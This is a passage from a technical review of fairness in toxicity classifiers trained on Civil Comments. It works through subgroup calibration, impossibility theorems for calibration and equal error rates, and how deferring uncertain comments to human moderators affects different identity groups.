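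The gaps under reweighting remain after these checks. For all eight identities, the bootstrap midpoints are 1.01 to 1.03 times the reported ECEs, which indicates that the ECEs mostly reflect real errors rather than noise. Reweighting also pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, so only a few bins contain many comments, and less noise adds up across bins. For comments about white people, the ECE rose from 0.087 to 0.257, far more than sampling noise could explain.

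### Subgroup calibration on larger test sets

Research on multicalibration provides better evidence about ERM. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within many overlapping groups at once. The *WILDS* test set has at least 3,500 comments for each identity, so noise should contribute less than about 0.02 to a group's ECE.

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, trained DistilBERT on Civil Comments with ERM and averaged the results over three random splits of the training and validation data. The overall ECE was 0.021, and the worst group's was 0.065. They then adjusted the scores with isotonic regression, which corrects scores without changing their order. They fitted a single correction for all comments, without using identity labels, and it reduced the overall ECE to 0.002 and the worst group's to 0.032. About half of the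 worst group's error therefore disappeared without any adjustment specific to that group. The corrected scores were evaluated on the same test comments, so noise can explain at most about half of the original 0.065.

They found a smaller problem in tabular data on income, credit and health. Neural networks trained by ERM were already about as well calibrated on their worst groups as networks with a multicalibration step, except on one mortgage dataset. This fits Liu and colleagues' theorem if these models come closer to the lowest possible loss than text classifiers do.

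Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, found a larger calibration error on the *WILDS* test set. They used smoothed ECE, which averages smoothly over nearby scores instead of using fixed bins. DistilBERT's worst-group error was 0.119. It fell to 0.071 after they corrected each group's average score and to 0.025 after they applied their multicalibration method. The last figure suggests that little of the 0.119 is noise.

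Much of this error also affected comments outside the worst group. The multicalibration method lowered the average squared error over all comments from 0.0589 to 0.0516. If better calibration accounts for all of that improvement, the original scores were off by about 0.085 on average (the square root of the difference). Jin and colleagues' model was therefore poorly calibrated overall, unlike Surana's ERM model.

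The result also depends on the training run. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, trained BERT five times with different random seeds and tested it on about 89,600 comments. The overall ECE averaged 0.016 (standard deviation 0.009), and the worst-group ECE averaged 0.098 (standard deviation 0.098). Four runs near 0.05 and one near 0.27, for example, would produce the worst-group figures. A single run like Surana's could fall at either end of such a range.

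| Work | Model trained by ERM | Overall ECE | Worst-group ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surana | DistilBERT | 0.013 | 0.144 |
| Hansen and colleagues | DistilBERT | 0.021 | 0.065 |
| Jin and colleagues | DistilBERT | not reported | 0.119 (smoothed) |
| Futami and Ishida | BERT | 0.016 | 0.098 |

These studies support Surana's claim that a low overall ECE can hide poor calibration for some identities. They don't confirm the claim that ERM is miscalibrated for every identity, because they report only the worst group. Picking the worst of many groups also inflates the reported error, since chance affects which group looks worst.

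Multicalibration research often uses another measure that makes errors in small groups look negligible. Jin and colleagues use a definition that multiplies each group's error by the group's share of all comments. By that measure, the reweighted model's ECE of 0.257 for comments about white people would shrink to 0.0035.

### Whether the scores are too high or too low

ECE shows how far the scores are from the toxic shares, but not in which direction. In the three-bin example, the scores were too low in the lowest bin and too high in the other two. Reversing all three errors would give the same ECE.

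Surana describes ERM as systematically overconfident on comments that mention identities. The average scores of benign comments don't clearly support this. Under the same normal approximation, but with each test group's own toxic share, a calibrated model would give these averages:

| Benign comments that mention | Calibrated model | ERM, measured |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.27 | 0.214 |
| Muslims | 0.12 | 0.147 |
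| Gay or lesbian people | 0.18 | 0.167 |

ERM's average is higher than expected for Muslims but lower for the other two.

For reweighted ERM, we can infer more about the direction of the miscalibration from the published figures. ECE can't exceed the average distance between the scores and the labels, with 1 for toxic and 0 for benign. The ECE was 0.257 on 276 comments about white people, so these distances add up to at least 70.9. The benign comments contribute only 23.6, the sum of their scores calculated earlier. At least 47.3 must therefore come from the 93 toxic comments, so their average score was at most 0.49.

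The average score for the whole group was therefore at most 0.25, although raters called 34% of its comments toxic. By the same calculation, the average for comments about gay or lesbian people was at most 0.20, although raters called 27% of them toxic. For comments about Muslims, the calculation doesn't show whether scores were too high or too low on average. Much of the large calibration gap for comments about white people therefore comes from scores that were too low, which is consistent with the toxic comments missed at a threshold of 0.5.

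This is the opposite of the ideal log-odds shift. For a model that separates the comments as well as ERM does, that shift would give comments about white people an ECE of about 0.17, with every score too high. It would also give the background an ECE of about 0.16, but Surana measured 0.025.

The low background ECE suggests that the loss in BNSP AUC under reweighting probably came mostly from lower scores for toxic comments about Christians, rather than from a general rise in background scores. The average background score can't differ from the toxic share of background comments by more than the ECE. A uniform upward shift of about 0.5 in log-odds would already produce an ECE of about 0.025, yet it would lower the BNSP AUC for comments about Christians by only about 0.02, compared with the measured loss of 0.120.

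### Harmless comments with very high scores

The few benign comments that reweighting pushed close to 1 show the opposite error, and group DRO produced such comments too. These are the shares of benign comments above two high thresholds:

| Benign comments that mention | Method | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | ERM | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| | Reweighted | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| | Group DRO | 9.3% | 3.3% |
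| Muslims | ERM | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| | Reweighted | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| | Group DRO | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Gay or lesbian people | ERM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Reweighted | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| | Group DRO | 3.2% | 2.1% |

The percentages fit groups of about 183, 202 and 94 benign comments. Across the three groups, reweighting put about 16 comments above 0.99, group DRO about 11, and ERM none. These counts are too small to show whether reweighting or group DRO is worse.

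If scores above 0.99 were calibrated, fewer than 1% of the comments with those scores would be benign. Under reweighting, given the limit on the toxic comments' average score, at most 46 toxic comments about white people could have scored above 0.99, and about seven benign ones did. So at least 13% of the comments about white people above 0.99 were benign, and a site that automatically deletes everything above that score would remove them.

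Surana lists five benign comments about white people that ERM already scored above 0.6. The score for "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" rose from 0.68 under ERM to 0.99 under reweighting and 0.98 under group DRO. The score for "His skin is white like the Clintons" rose from 0.91 to 0.99 under both. Some of these errors depend on debatable labels. For example, another of the five comments refers to "the Nazi scum in Charlottesville", and other raters might have called it toxic.

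### Equal calibration error with unequal meaning

Group DRO also raised scores more generally. The average score for benign comments rose from 0.214 to 0.253 for white people, from 0.147 to 0.198 for Muslims and from 0.167 to 0.189 for gay or lesbian people. Surana reports that between 68% and 76% of the comments in these groups received higher scores.

Background scores must have been too high as well. Only about 8% of background comments are toxic, so scores that were too low could contribute at most 0.08 to the ECE of 0.118, even if every toxic comment scored 0. A uniform upward shift of about 2 in log-odds would produce the whole ECE. The derivation predicts a similar shift, 2.44, for the background under reweighted ERM, so the predicted shift may have appeared in the model trained by group DRO instead.

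Such a shift can produce a calibration gap near zero without making scores comparable. The ideal reweighted model would have an ECE of about 0.17 for comments about white people and 0.16 for the background, a gap of +0.01. But a score of 0.5 would mean a 28% chance of toxicity for a comment about white people and an 8% chance for a background comment. Surana's small gaps for group DRO therefore don't establish that group DRO's scores mean the same for every identity. A direct test would take identity and background comments with the same score and compare the share of each that is toxic.

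## Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

Suppose a model passes that test, so that a score means the same for every identity. Harmless comments that mention gay people would probably score higher on average than harmless background comments, and a fixed threshold would usually remove a larger share of them. Better training can shrink this difference, but as long as base rates differ and the model makes mistakes, no training method can keep scores calibrated and also equalise average scores across identities for both harmless and toxic comments.

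### Three conditions that rarely hold together

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied three conditions, which for comments are:

1. Scores are calibrated within each group.
2. Benign comments have the same average score in every group.
3. Toxic comments have the same average score in every group.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts every label perfectly.

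The core of the proof takes two lines. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of its benign comments and y the average score of its toxic ones. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to b, so

(1 − b)x + by = b, which gives x = b/(1 − b) × (1 − y)

The factor b/(1 − b) is 0.087 for the background and 0.396 for comments about gay people. If the average score of toxic comments, y, is 0.60 in both groups, the average score of benign comments, x, must be 0.035 for the background and 0.159 for comments about gay people. The two groups can have the same x and the same y only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

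The proof uses only scores and labels, so it applies to scores from ERM, reweighted ERM, group DRO or a human moderator who writes down probabilities. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

### False positives at a threshold

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar conflict for yes-or-no decisions. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and the miss rate is the share of toxic comments that the site fails to flag. Among n comments, the site flags n × b × (1 − miss rate) toxic ones and n × (1 − b) × FPR benign ones, where FPR is the false positive rate. The ratio of benign to toxic comments among those flagged is also (1 − precision)/precision. Setting the two ratios equal gives

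FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If precision and miss rate are the same in two groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. With a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.3, 10,000 comments of each kind would give:

| | Background | Mention gay people |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 800 | 2,838 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 560 | 1,987 |
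| Benign comments | 9,200 | 7,162 |
| Benign comments flagged | 140 | 497 |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 6.9% |

A site could lower the false positive rate for comments about gay people from 6.9% to the background's 1.5% at the same precision, but it would then miss 85% of the toxic comments about gay people. It could instead keep both miss rates at 30% and equalize the false positive rates by letting precision differ. Lowering the rate for comments about gay people to 1.5% would then require 95% precision on those comments, which the model may not be able to reach. Raising the background rate to 6.9% would be easier, but more than half of the flagged background comments would be harmless. Chouldechova found the same tradeoff in data on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Equal false positive rates at equal precision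 would have raised the miss rate for Black defendants to about 70%.

Calibration doesn't guarantee equal precision, because the precision of a calibrated score is the average score of the flagged comments, which can differ between groups. The normal approximation used earlier gives an estimate of the error rates for a perfectly calibrated model with a threshold of 0.5, using ERM's subgroup AUC of 0.848 for comments about gay people and its overall AUC of 0.940 to approximate the background. The false positive rate would be 8.6% for comments about gay people and 1.4% for the background. The miss rates would be much closer, at 46% and 50%.

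Because precision can differ between groups, calibrated scores can sometimes produce equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, proved that this is possible at one chosen threshold if the model separates toxic from benign comments well enough in both groups. At a threshold of 0.5 and the base rates above, the site would have to catch toxic comments at a rate at least 11.5 times its false positive rate in both groups. Under the normal approximation, the site can meet that condition for comments about gay people only up to a catch rate of about 32%, with a false positive rate of 2.8%. It would wrongly flag far fewer benign comments about gay people, but it would catch 32% of toxic comments instead of about half, and the background's false positive rate would double. By Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, the two groups would still differ in the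 average score of their benign comments, their toxic comments or both.

### How much of the difference better training could remove

The theorem leaves the size of the conflict open. Liu and colleagues, whose calibration theorem appeared in the previous section, also derived the average scores of benign and toxic comments in a calibrated group. Their formulas become simple with one extra quantity. Let u be the average of s(1 − s) over the group, divided by b(1 − b). It is 0 for a perfect model and 1 for a model that gives every comment the base rate, so it measures how much the model leaves unexplained. Then

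average benign score = u × b

average toxic score = 1 − u × (1 − b)

If u is the same in two groups, both averages differ by u times the difference in base rates. The next table estimates these averages for a calibrated model with ERM's AUCs, again under the normal approximation and with the overall AUC standing in for the background's. For white people, gay people and Muslims it uses the toxic shares in Surana's test set. The last column shows the benign average if the model separated each group as well as it separates the background:

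| Comments | Base rate | u | Toxic average | Benign average | Benign average with the background's u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 8% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Christian | 9% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Muslim | 18% | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Gay or lesbian | 27% | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| White | 34% | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Benign comments that mention white people score 0.23 higher on average than benign background comments. About 0.09 of that gap arises because the model separates toxic from benign comments poorly, and better training might remove it. The other 0.14 follows from the base rate and would shrink only if the model improved on every group, including the background.

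Changing the model can raise subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC together, whereas reweighting and group DRO raised one measure at the expense of another. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) compared a convolutional network with RoBERTa, using the same data and loss function. Averaged across identities, RoBERTa had a subgroup AUC of 0.874, compared with 0.822 for the convolutional network, a BPSN AUC of 0.898 compared with 0.788, and a BNSP AUC of 0.958 compared with 0.950.

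Liu and colleagues' main result on this subject is a lower bound. They define the separation gap as the average difference between the mean score for a group and label and the mean score for that label overall. For the ideal score, the gap is at least

C × average |group's base rate − overall base rate|

where C is the value of u that remains when the model uses all the available information. Any other score can fall below this bound by at most 2 × √(excess loss / κ), with κ and the excess loss defined as before. A model close to the lowest possible loss must therefore violate equal error rates, in the sense of equal average scores, if base rates differ and labels are partly unpredictable. In their experiments on income data, more training examples brought scores closer to sufficiency, but the separation gap did not shrink.

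The bound is of little use for small groups. Comments about gay people make up 0.65% of Surana's test set, so the bound guarantees a positive gap for them only if the excess loss is below about 0.000001. The formulas for the averages are more useful for such groups because they apply to each group separately.

Surana concludes that choosing a training method means choosing which kind of fairness to prioritise. The theorems support only part of this. They rule out combining calibration with average scores that are equal across groups for both benign and toxic comments. But they don't imply that reweighting must give toxic comments about white people such low scores, or that group DRO must inflate background scores, both of which are failures of particular training runs.

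### What can accompany calibration

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) proves that a calibrated classifier can equalise one kind of error across groups, measured for example by the average score of benign comments, but cannot equalise two unless its predictions are perfect.

Satisfying even one equal-error constraint can make a calibrated classifier less accurate. If the developer can't improve the model for the group with the larger errors, they have to make it worse for the other group. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing a random fraction of the other group's scores with that group's base rate, which preserves calibration. They prove that no other calibrated method equalizes the error rates with fewer errors.

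For comments about Christians, the table implies that a site would have to replace the scores of about 23% of background comments with the base rate, 0.08. Violent threats and harmless comments within that 23% would then get the same score. For comments about Muslims, gay people or white people, the constraint is impossible to meet. If background scores are calibrated, the average score of benign background comments can be at most 0.08, which happens when every comment gets the base rate, but the benign averages for those three groups are 0.12 or more. Pleiss and colleagues found the same impossibility when they tried to equalise false positives in COMPAS scores.

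Equalizing the averages for toxic comments would require much less adjustment, since the estimates for all five groups already lie between 0.46 and 0.51. A higher base rate raises the toxic average and poorer separation lowers it, so the two effects partly cancel. For benign comments both effects raise the average, so most of the difference affects people who write harmless comments about these groups.

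### The same conflict in a ranking

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem concerns average scores, but a similar conflict affects the order of comments. Calibrated scores with normally distributed log-odds give a lower BPSN AUC than BNSP AUC for any identity whose base rate exceeds the background's. The two become equal if the developer lowers the identity's log-odds by

log(b_I/(1 − b_I)) − log(b_B/(1 − b_B))

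where b_I and b_B are the base rates of the identity and the background. For comments about gay people this is 1.52, exactly the relative shift that reweighted ERM would ideally produce. It would raise the BPSN AUC from 0.77 to 0.91 and lower the BNSP AUC from 0.97 to 0.91.

It would also break calibration. A comment about gay people with a 50% chance of being toxic would score 0.18, the same as a background comment with an 18% chance. Lowering an identity's scores improves both calibration and the BPSN AUC only while those scores are too high, as they were for "I am a gay man" in the early Wikipedia classifiers. Once the scores are calibrated, any further shift that raises the BPSN AUC makes calibration worse.

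Training directly for ranking doesn't avoid the problem. Kallus and Zhou's model of reoffending was calibrated for both Black and white defendants, but its cross-group AUCs were unequal. When they instead used an algorithm that optimises the overall ranking and then calibrated its scores, the two AUCs were 0.599 and 0.827, no closer together than before.

### Premises open to challenge

The mathematics is secure, but its relevance depends on the labels, the base rates and the value of calibration.

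In every formula above, "toxic" means that raters called a comment toxic. Suppose that in the earlier example, 500 of the 2,838 comments about gay people labelled toxic are harmless, and the site flags 70% of those 500. The measured false positive rate is 6.9%, but the true rate is 11%, because 350 wrongful removals count as correct. A model can be perfectly calibrated to such labels and still be unfair. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their AUCs also assume reliable labels. Chouldechova raises the same concern about crime data. US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may not have been caught.

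Base rates can also be artefacts of who rates the comments and which comments end up in the data. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for other participants, and *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) found strong disagreement between LGBTQ and control raters on over 12% of comments. In Duchêne and colleagues' count of nearly two million comments, 28.28% of those about homosexual people were toxic. This is almost the same as Borkan and colleagues' figure, but both come from the same news sites. The conflict would not arise on a site where people insulted every group equally often.

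Reweighted ERM makes every group half toxic in the weighted training data, so equal calibration and equal error rates are compatible there. But changing the training data doesn't change the base rates in the comments the site receives, so the conflict returns when the site uses the scores.

The most contested premise is that calibration is valuable. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) defends it by arguing that miscalibrated scores lead to unjustified differences in treatment. It also argues that equal false positive rates require a lower threshold for the group with the lower base rate, regardless of that group's interests. In the calibrated example with false positive rates of 8.6% and 1.4%, a site could equalise the rates by lowering the threshold for background comments from 0.5 to 0.13. The site would then delete background comments that are very probably harmless, which is hard to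 defend as fair to anyone.

But calibration does little for someone whose harmless comment is removed because other people's comments about the same group are often abusive. Chouldechova suggests that, for this reason, unequal precision may sometimes be the better choice. Liu and colleagues think calibration is an adequate standard only where one would expect ordinary training with enough data to be fair. A site that uses scores only to sort a review queue doesn't need calibration, so it can lower the scores of comments about one group without misleading anyone about probabilities.

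## Abstention: who benefits when uncertain comments go to a person

A site that lets the classifier decide only the easy cases relies more on the classifier's scores, because they also determine which cases count as easy. The usual measure of confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the toxicity score, so it ranges from 0.5 to 1. Moderators review every comment whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

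Coverage is the share of comments that the classifier decides. Selective risk is its error rate on those comments:

selective risk = wrong decisions / all decisions by the classifier

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines both for any loss function and describes the common practice of choosing the threshold after training to reach a target coverage.

### A risk-coverage curve by hand

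These ten invented comments are ordered from the classifier's most confident decision to its least confident. The classifier labels a comment toxic if its score is above 0.5.

| Comment | Group | Label | Score | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Background | Benign | 0.02 | 0.98 | Right |
| B | Background | Benign | 0.05 | 0.95 | Right |
| C | Gay | Toxic | 0.06 | 0.94 | Wrong |
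| D | Background | Toxic | 0.90 | 0.90 | Right |
| E | Gay | Benign | 0.12 | 0.88 | Right |
| F | Background | Benign | 0.20 | 0.80 | Right |
| G | Gay | Benign | 0.72 | 0.72 | Wrong |
| H | Background | Toxic | 0.35 | 0.65 | Wrong |
| I | Gay | Toxic | 0.60 | 0.60 | Right |
| J | Background | Benign | 0.55 | 0.55 | Wrong |

Sending comments to a moderator from the bottom of the list upwards gives the risk-coverage curve:

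| Coverage | Overall risk | Background | Comments about gay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| 80% | 3 of 8 (38%) | 1 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| 60% | 1 of 6 (17%) | 0 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| 40% | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

At 60% coverage, overall risk has fallen by more than half and the background has no errors left, but the classifier still gets half of its decisions about gay people wrong. This is because of comment C, which is abusive but scores only 0.06. That score makes it one of the classifier's most confident decisions, so it is among the last comments to go to a person.

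Deferring by confidence is well justified if the scores are true probabilities. Suppose that a review is c times as bad as an error. Chow's rule then minimizes the expected loss by deferring every comment whose probability of toxicity lies between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, moderators review every comment between 0.2 and 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the site only needs to know which side of 0.2 and 0.8 each comment falls on, not its exact probability. But *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns against the rule when a model's probability estimates are inexact, as every toxicity classifier's are.

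### Why abstaining can widen accuracy gaps

The standard analysis comes from Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They measure confidence as half the log-odds of the predicted label, which is 0 at a score of 0.5 and 1.1 at a score of 0.9. This puts comments in the same order as the larger of p and 1 − p. A comment's margin is its confidence if the decision is right, and minus its confidence if the decision is wrong. With a threshold τ, the classifier's right decisions have margins of at least τ, its wrong decisions have margins of at most −τ, and moderators get everything in between. If F(t) is the share of a group's margins below t, then

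selective accuracy = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ))

Raising τ slightly above zero removes the comments with margins just above or just below zero. If margins are spread smoothly, about half of these comments fall on each side, so the classifier would have got about half of them right. Removing them raises accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and lowers it for a group that starts below 50%. Jones and colleagues proved that accuracy keeps moving in the same direction as τ increases if the distribution of margins is symmetric and meets a mild condition on its shape, as the normal distribution does.

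How abstention affects a group therefore depends largely on the group's accuracy at full coverage. In the celebrity photographs described earlier, the worst group started below 50% accuracy, and its accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more. On MultiNLI, every group started above 50%. When the classifier abstained on half the examples, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, but the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

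That growth isn't inevitable. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a group-agnostic reference, an imaginary classifier that keeps as many right and wrong decisions as the real one but chooses which to keep at random, without regard to group. If the reference keeps 80% of the right decisions and 20% of the wrong ones, a group with 90% accuracy rises to 97% and a group with 60% accuracy rises to 86%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to about 12. On all five of their datasets, the real classifiers did worse than the reference on the worst group. They also proved that a group's accuracy can never exceed the reference's if its margins have the same bell-like (log-concave) shape as everyone else's and differ only in being lower.

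One of the datasets was CivilComments-WILDS, on which the researchers trained BERT with ERM. They divided comments into four groups by toxicity and by whether they mention Christianity. Toxic comments that mention Christianity were the smallest group, at 2,446 of the 269,038 training comments, and tended to have the lowest accuracy. Mentions of Christianity go with harmless comments, so the model misses abuse that contains them, which is the opposite of the error on "I am a gay man". As the model abstained on more comments, the worst group's accuracy on the rest sometimes rose and sometimes fell. According to a summary by the Stanford AI Lab, it never gained more than 10 points before so few comments were left that the estimates became noisy.

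### What abstention did under ERM

Surana's ERM model shows the expected fall in overall risk, and a gap for comments about white people that remains large. The last four columns give each identity's error rate minus the background's:

| Coverage | Overall risk | White | Muslim | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | +0.199 | +0.093 | +0.036 | +0.051 |
| 90% | 2.41% | +0.131 | +0.022 | +0.020 | +0.009 |
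| 80% | 1.26% | +0.135 | +0.008 | +0.011 | −0.002 |
| 70% | 0.75% | +0.114 | +0.037 | +0.001 | −0.003 |

Surana concludes that abstention makes comments that mention identities much less safe than background comments, and that the risk for white people is at least 14% at every coverage level under all three methods. The table doesn't support the second claim. At 70% coverage, the background's risk can't be much higher than the overall 0.75%, so the risk for white people was about 12%.

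The group-agnostic reference offers a way to check the first claim. At 70% coverage, the ERM model kept about 10% of its errors and 73% of its right decisions. Applying the same shares to every group gives the reference values below, and adding the background's risk to each gap gives the measured ones:

| Comments that mention | Risk at full coverage | Measured at 80% | Reference at 80% | Measured at 70% | Reference at 70% |
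|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 24% | 14.7% | 6.8% | 12.1% | 4.1% |
| Muslims | 14% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| Women | 8% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Men | 10% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Compared with even-handed abstention, comments about men did better and comments about women did about the same. Comments about Muslims did better at one level and worse at the other. Only comments about white people did clearly worse at both.

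Surana attributes their remaining risk to harmless comments with confidently high scores, such as "His skin is white like the Clintons" at 0.91. That can't be right for ERM at 70% coverage. ERM misclassified about 5% of the additional comments that went to moderators when coverage fell from 80% to 70%. Since ERM is well calibrated overall, its average confidence on those comments was probably near 0.95, and the threshold at 70% coverage was higher still. Only 0.5% of the benign comments about white people, or one comment, scored above 0.9 under ERM. That was apparently the Clinton comment, which at 0.91 would have gone to a moderator. The remaining errors must have been toxic comments with scores close to 0, like comment C in the example.

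Some of these may be comments that raters disagreed on. Jones and colleagues found two groups in Civil Comments for which accuracy rose unusually slowly as the classifier abstained more, even under group DRO. This pattern disappeared when they removed comments that only 50% to 60% of raters had called toxic.

### Who waits for a moderator

The figures for Muslims suggest that a stricter threshold defers a disproportionate share of the comments about them. Risk on these comments rose from about 2.0% to 4.4% when coverage fell from 80% to 70%. A stricter threshold can't add errors, so the number of comments about Muslims that the classifier decided must have fallen by about half or more, while the total number it decided fell by only an eighth. This difference also means that the table applies one threshold to all comments. If Surana's separate curve for white people is instead based on ranking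 their comments only against each other, its 14% and the table's 12% can both be correct.

The normal approximation from the earlier sections gives an idea of how unequal deferral was. For a calibrated model with ERM's overall AUC and an 8% base rate, it predicts risks of 5.3%, 2.4%, 1.3% and 0.7% at the four coverage levels, almost exactly what Surana measured. At 80% coverage, moderators would get every comment that scores between about 0.085 and 0.915:

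| Comments | Share sent to a moderator |
|---|---|
| Background | 18% |
| Mention Christians | 21% |
| Mention women | 34% |
| Mention Muslims | 49% |
| Mention gay or lesbian people | 67% |
| Mention white people | 91% |

If this is roughly right, the classifier decided only about 25 of the 276 comments about white people, so a risk of 14.7% means three or four errors. At 70% coverage, a risk of 12% could be one error in eight decisions. The persistent gap for white people is therefore much less certain than it looks in the table.

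Selective risk also leaves out what happens to the deferred comments. If moderators always decide correctly, the error rate over all comments, including deferred ones, falls at 80% coverage from 24% to about 1.3% for comments about white people and from 4.5% to about 1% for background comments. By that measure, abstention helps comments about white people most, but nine out of ten of them can't be posted until a moderator has time to review them.

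In *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023) simulated human review on tweets and short biographies by replacing the classifier's least certain predictions with the true labels. The gap in accuracy between dialects or genders generally shrank as they replaced a larger share of the predictions.

A site could instead set a separate threshold for each identity, so that moderators review 20% of each group. A calibrated model would then misclassify about 22% of the comments about white people that it decides, hardly better than at full coverage. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) describes a milder version of the same choice in software that predicts students' answers. With 20% of predictions deferred overall, the deferral rates for girls and boys were between 19% and 22%, but they ranged from 15–18% for younger year groups to 22–29% for older ones. The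 paper doesn't treat this gap as unfair, because the predictions for older students were harder.

That defence is weaker for comments, because a long wait can keep a comment out of a conversation. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can add to existing disadvantages. A site could even exploit abstention deliberately. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of strategic abstention, in which an institution uses uncertainty as an excuse to put off people it would rather not serve.

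### How much moderators can review

The number of moderators limits how many comments a site can defer. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, the 2021 study with a simulated moderator, therefore fixed the share of comments under review, from 0.1% to 20%. It defines review efficiency as the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have got wrong. If moderators never err, then

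combined accuracy = classifier's accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

In Surana's ERM results, efficiency falls quickly as moderators review more comments. The classifier makes 1,070 errors on 20,000 comments. The first 2,000 reviews catch about 636 of them, an efficiency of 32%. The next 2,000 catch about 232 (12%), and the 2,000 after that about 97 (5%). A site with few moderators therefore gets most of the benefit from its first reviews. Combined accuracy is already 97.8% when moderators review a tenth of the comments.

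The 2021 study trained its models on Wikipedia comments and then applied them to Civil Comments, to imitate a classifier used on unfamiliar topics. Review efficiency was more than 30 percentage points higher when moderators reviewed the least certain comments instead of the highest-scoring ones. This advantage shrank as review capacity grew, and reviewing the highest-scoring comments eventually became more efficient, at a lower capacity on Civil Comments than on Wikipedia. Even then, the combined system had a higher AUC when moderators reviewed the uncertain comments. The study didn't report results by identity, so it doesn't show which groups were affected by the errors the moderators caught.

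### Why group DRO helped in one experiment and failed in another

Jones and colleagues proposed group DRO as a remedy, reasoning that if abstention magnifies the accuracy gaps that exist at full coverage, training should close those gaps first. On all five datasets, abstention with group DRO raised both average and worst-group accuracy, and the worst group stayed close to the group-agnostic reference. Surana, by contrast, found that under group DRO overall risk rose as moderators took over more comments, and no identity benefited much.

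Surana attributes this to the model's ECE of 0.134, but a high ECE alone doesn't damage abstention. Multiplying every log-odds by three can make the scores badly miscalibrated, but it doesn't change the order of confidence, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same.

A log-odds shift does change how comments rank by confidence. The calibration results suggested that group DRO raised the log-odds of background comments by about 2, close to the 2.44 that balancing toxic and benign comments would ideally produce. With a shift of 2.44, a comment scored 0.9 has about a 44% chance of being toxic, so the classifier is highly confident when it flags a comment that is probably harmless. A comment scored just below 0.5 has about an 8% chance of being toxic, so the classifier sends moderators a comment that it would have judged correctly about 92% of the time.

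An example with 1,000 comments of three kinds shows how this can turn the curve upside down:

| Comments | True chance of toxicity | Calibrated confidence | Shifted score | Shifted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 44% | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The calibrated classifier defers the comments with a 44% chance of toxicity first, and its risk falls from 6.8% at full coverage to 2.7% at 90% and 2.0% at 50%. The shifted classifier defers those comments last, and its risk is 8.0% at both full and 90% coverage but rises to 12.8% at 50%.

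However, the curve rises here only because most harmless comments have nearly the same score. With normally distributed log-odds, a shift makes abstention much less effective but doesn't reverse it:

| Coverage | Overall risk, calibrated | Accuracy on toxic comments, calibrated | Overall risk, shifted | Accuracy on toxic comments, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.3% | 50% | 13.6% | 86% |
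| 90% | 2.4% | 49% | 10.2% | 90% |
| 80% | 1.3% | 49% | 7.5% | 92% |
| 70% | 0.7% | 49% | 5.3% | 95% |

This table accounts for much of the disagreement. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy separately for toxic and benign comments. By that measure, even a perfectly calibrated classifier fails, because its accuracy on the toxic comments it decides stays at about 50% however much it abstains. That resembles the nearly flat curve they found for ERM on Civil Comments. The shift appears to help by the same measure, since accuracy on toxic comments starts at 86% and rises as the classifier abstains more. Surana measured the error rate over all comments together, most of which are benign, and by that measure the shift makes the classifier worse.

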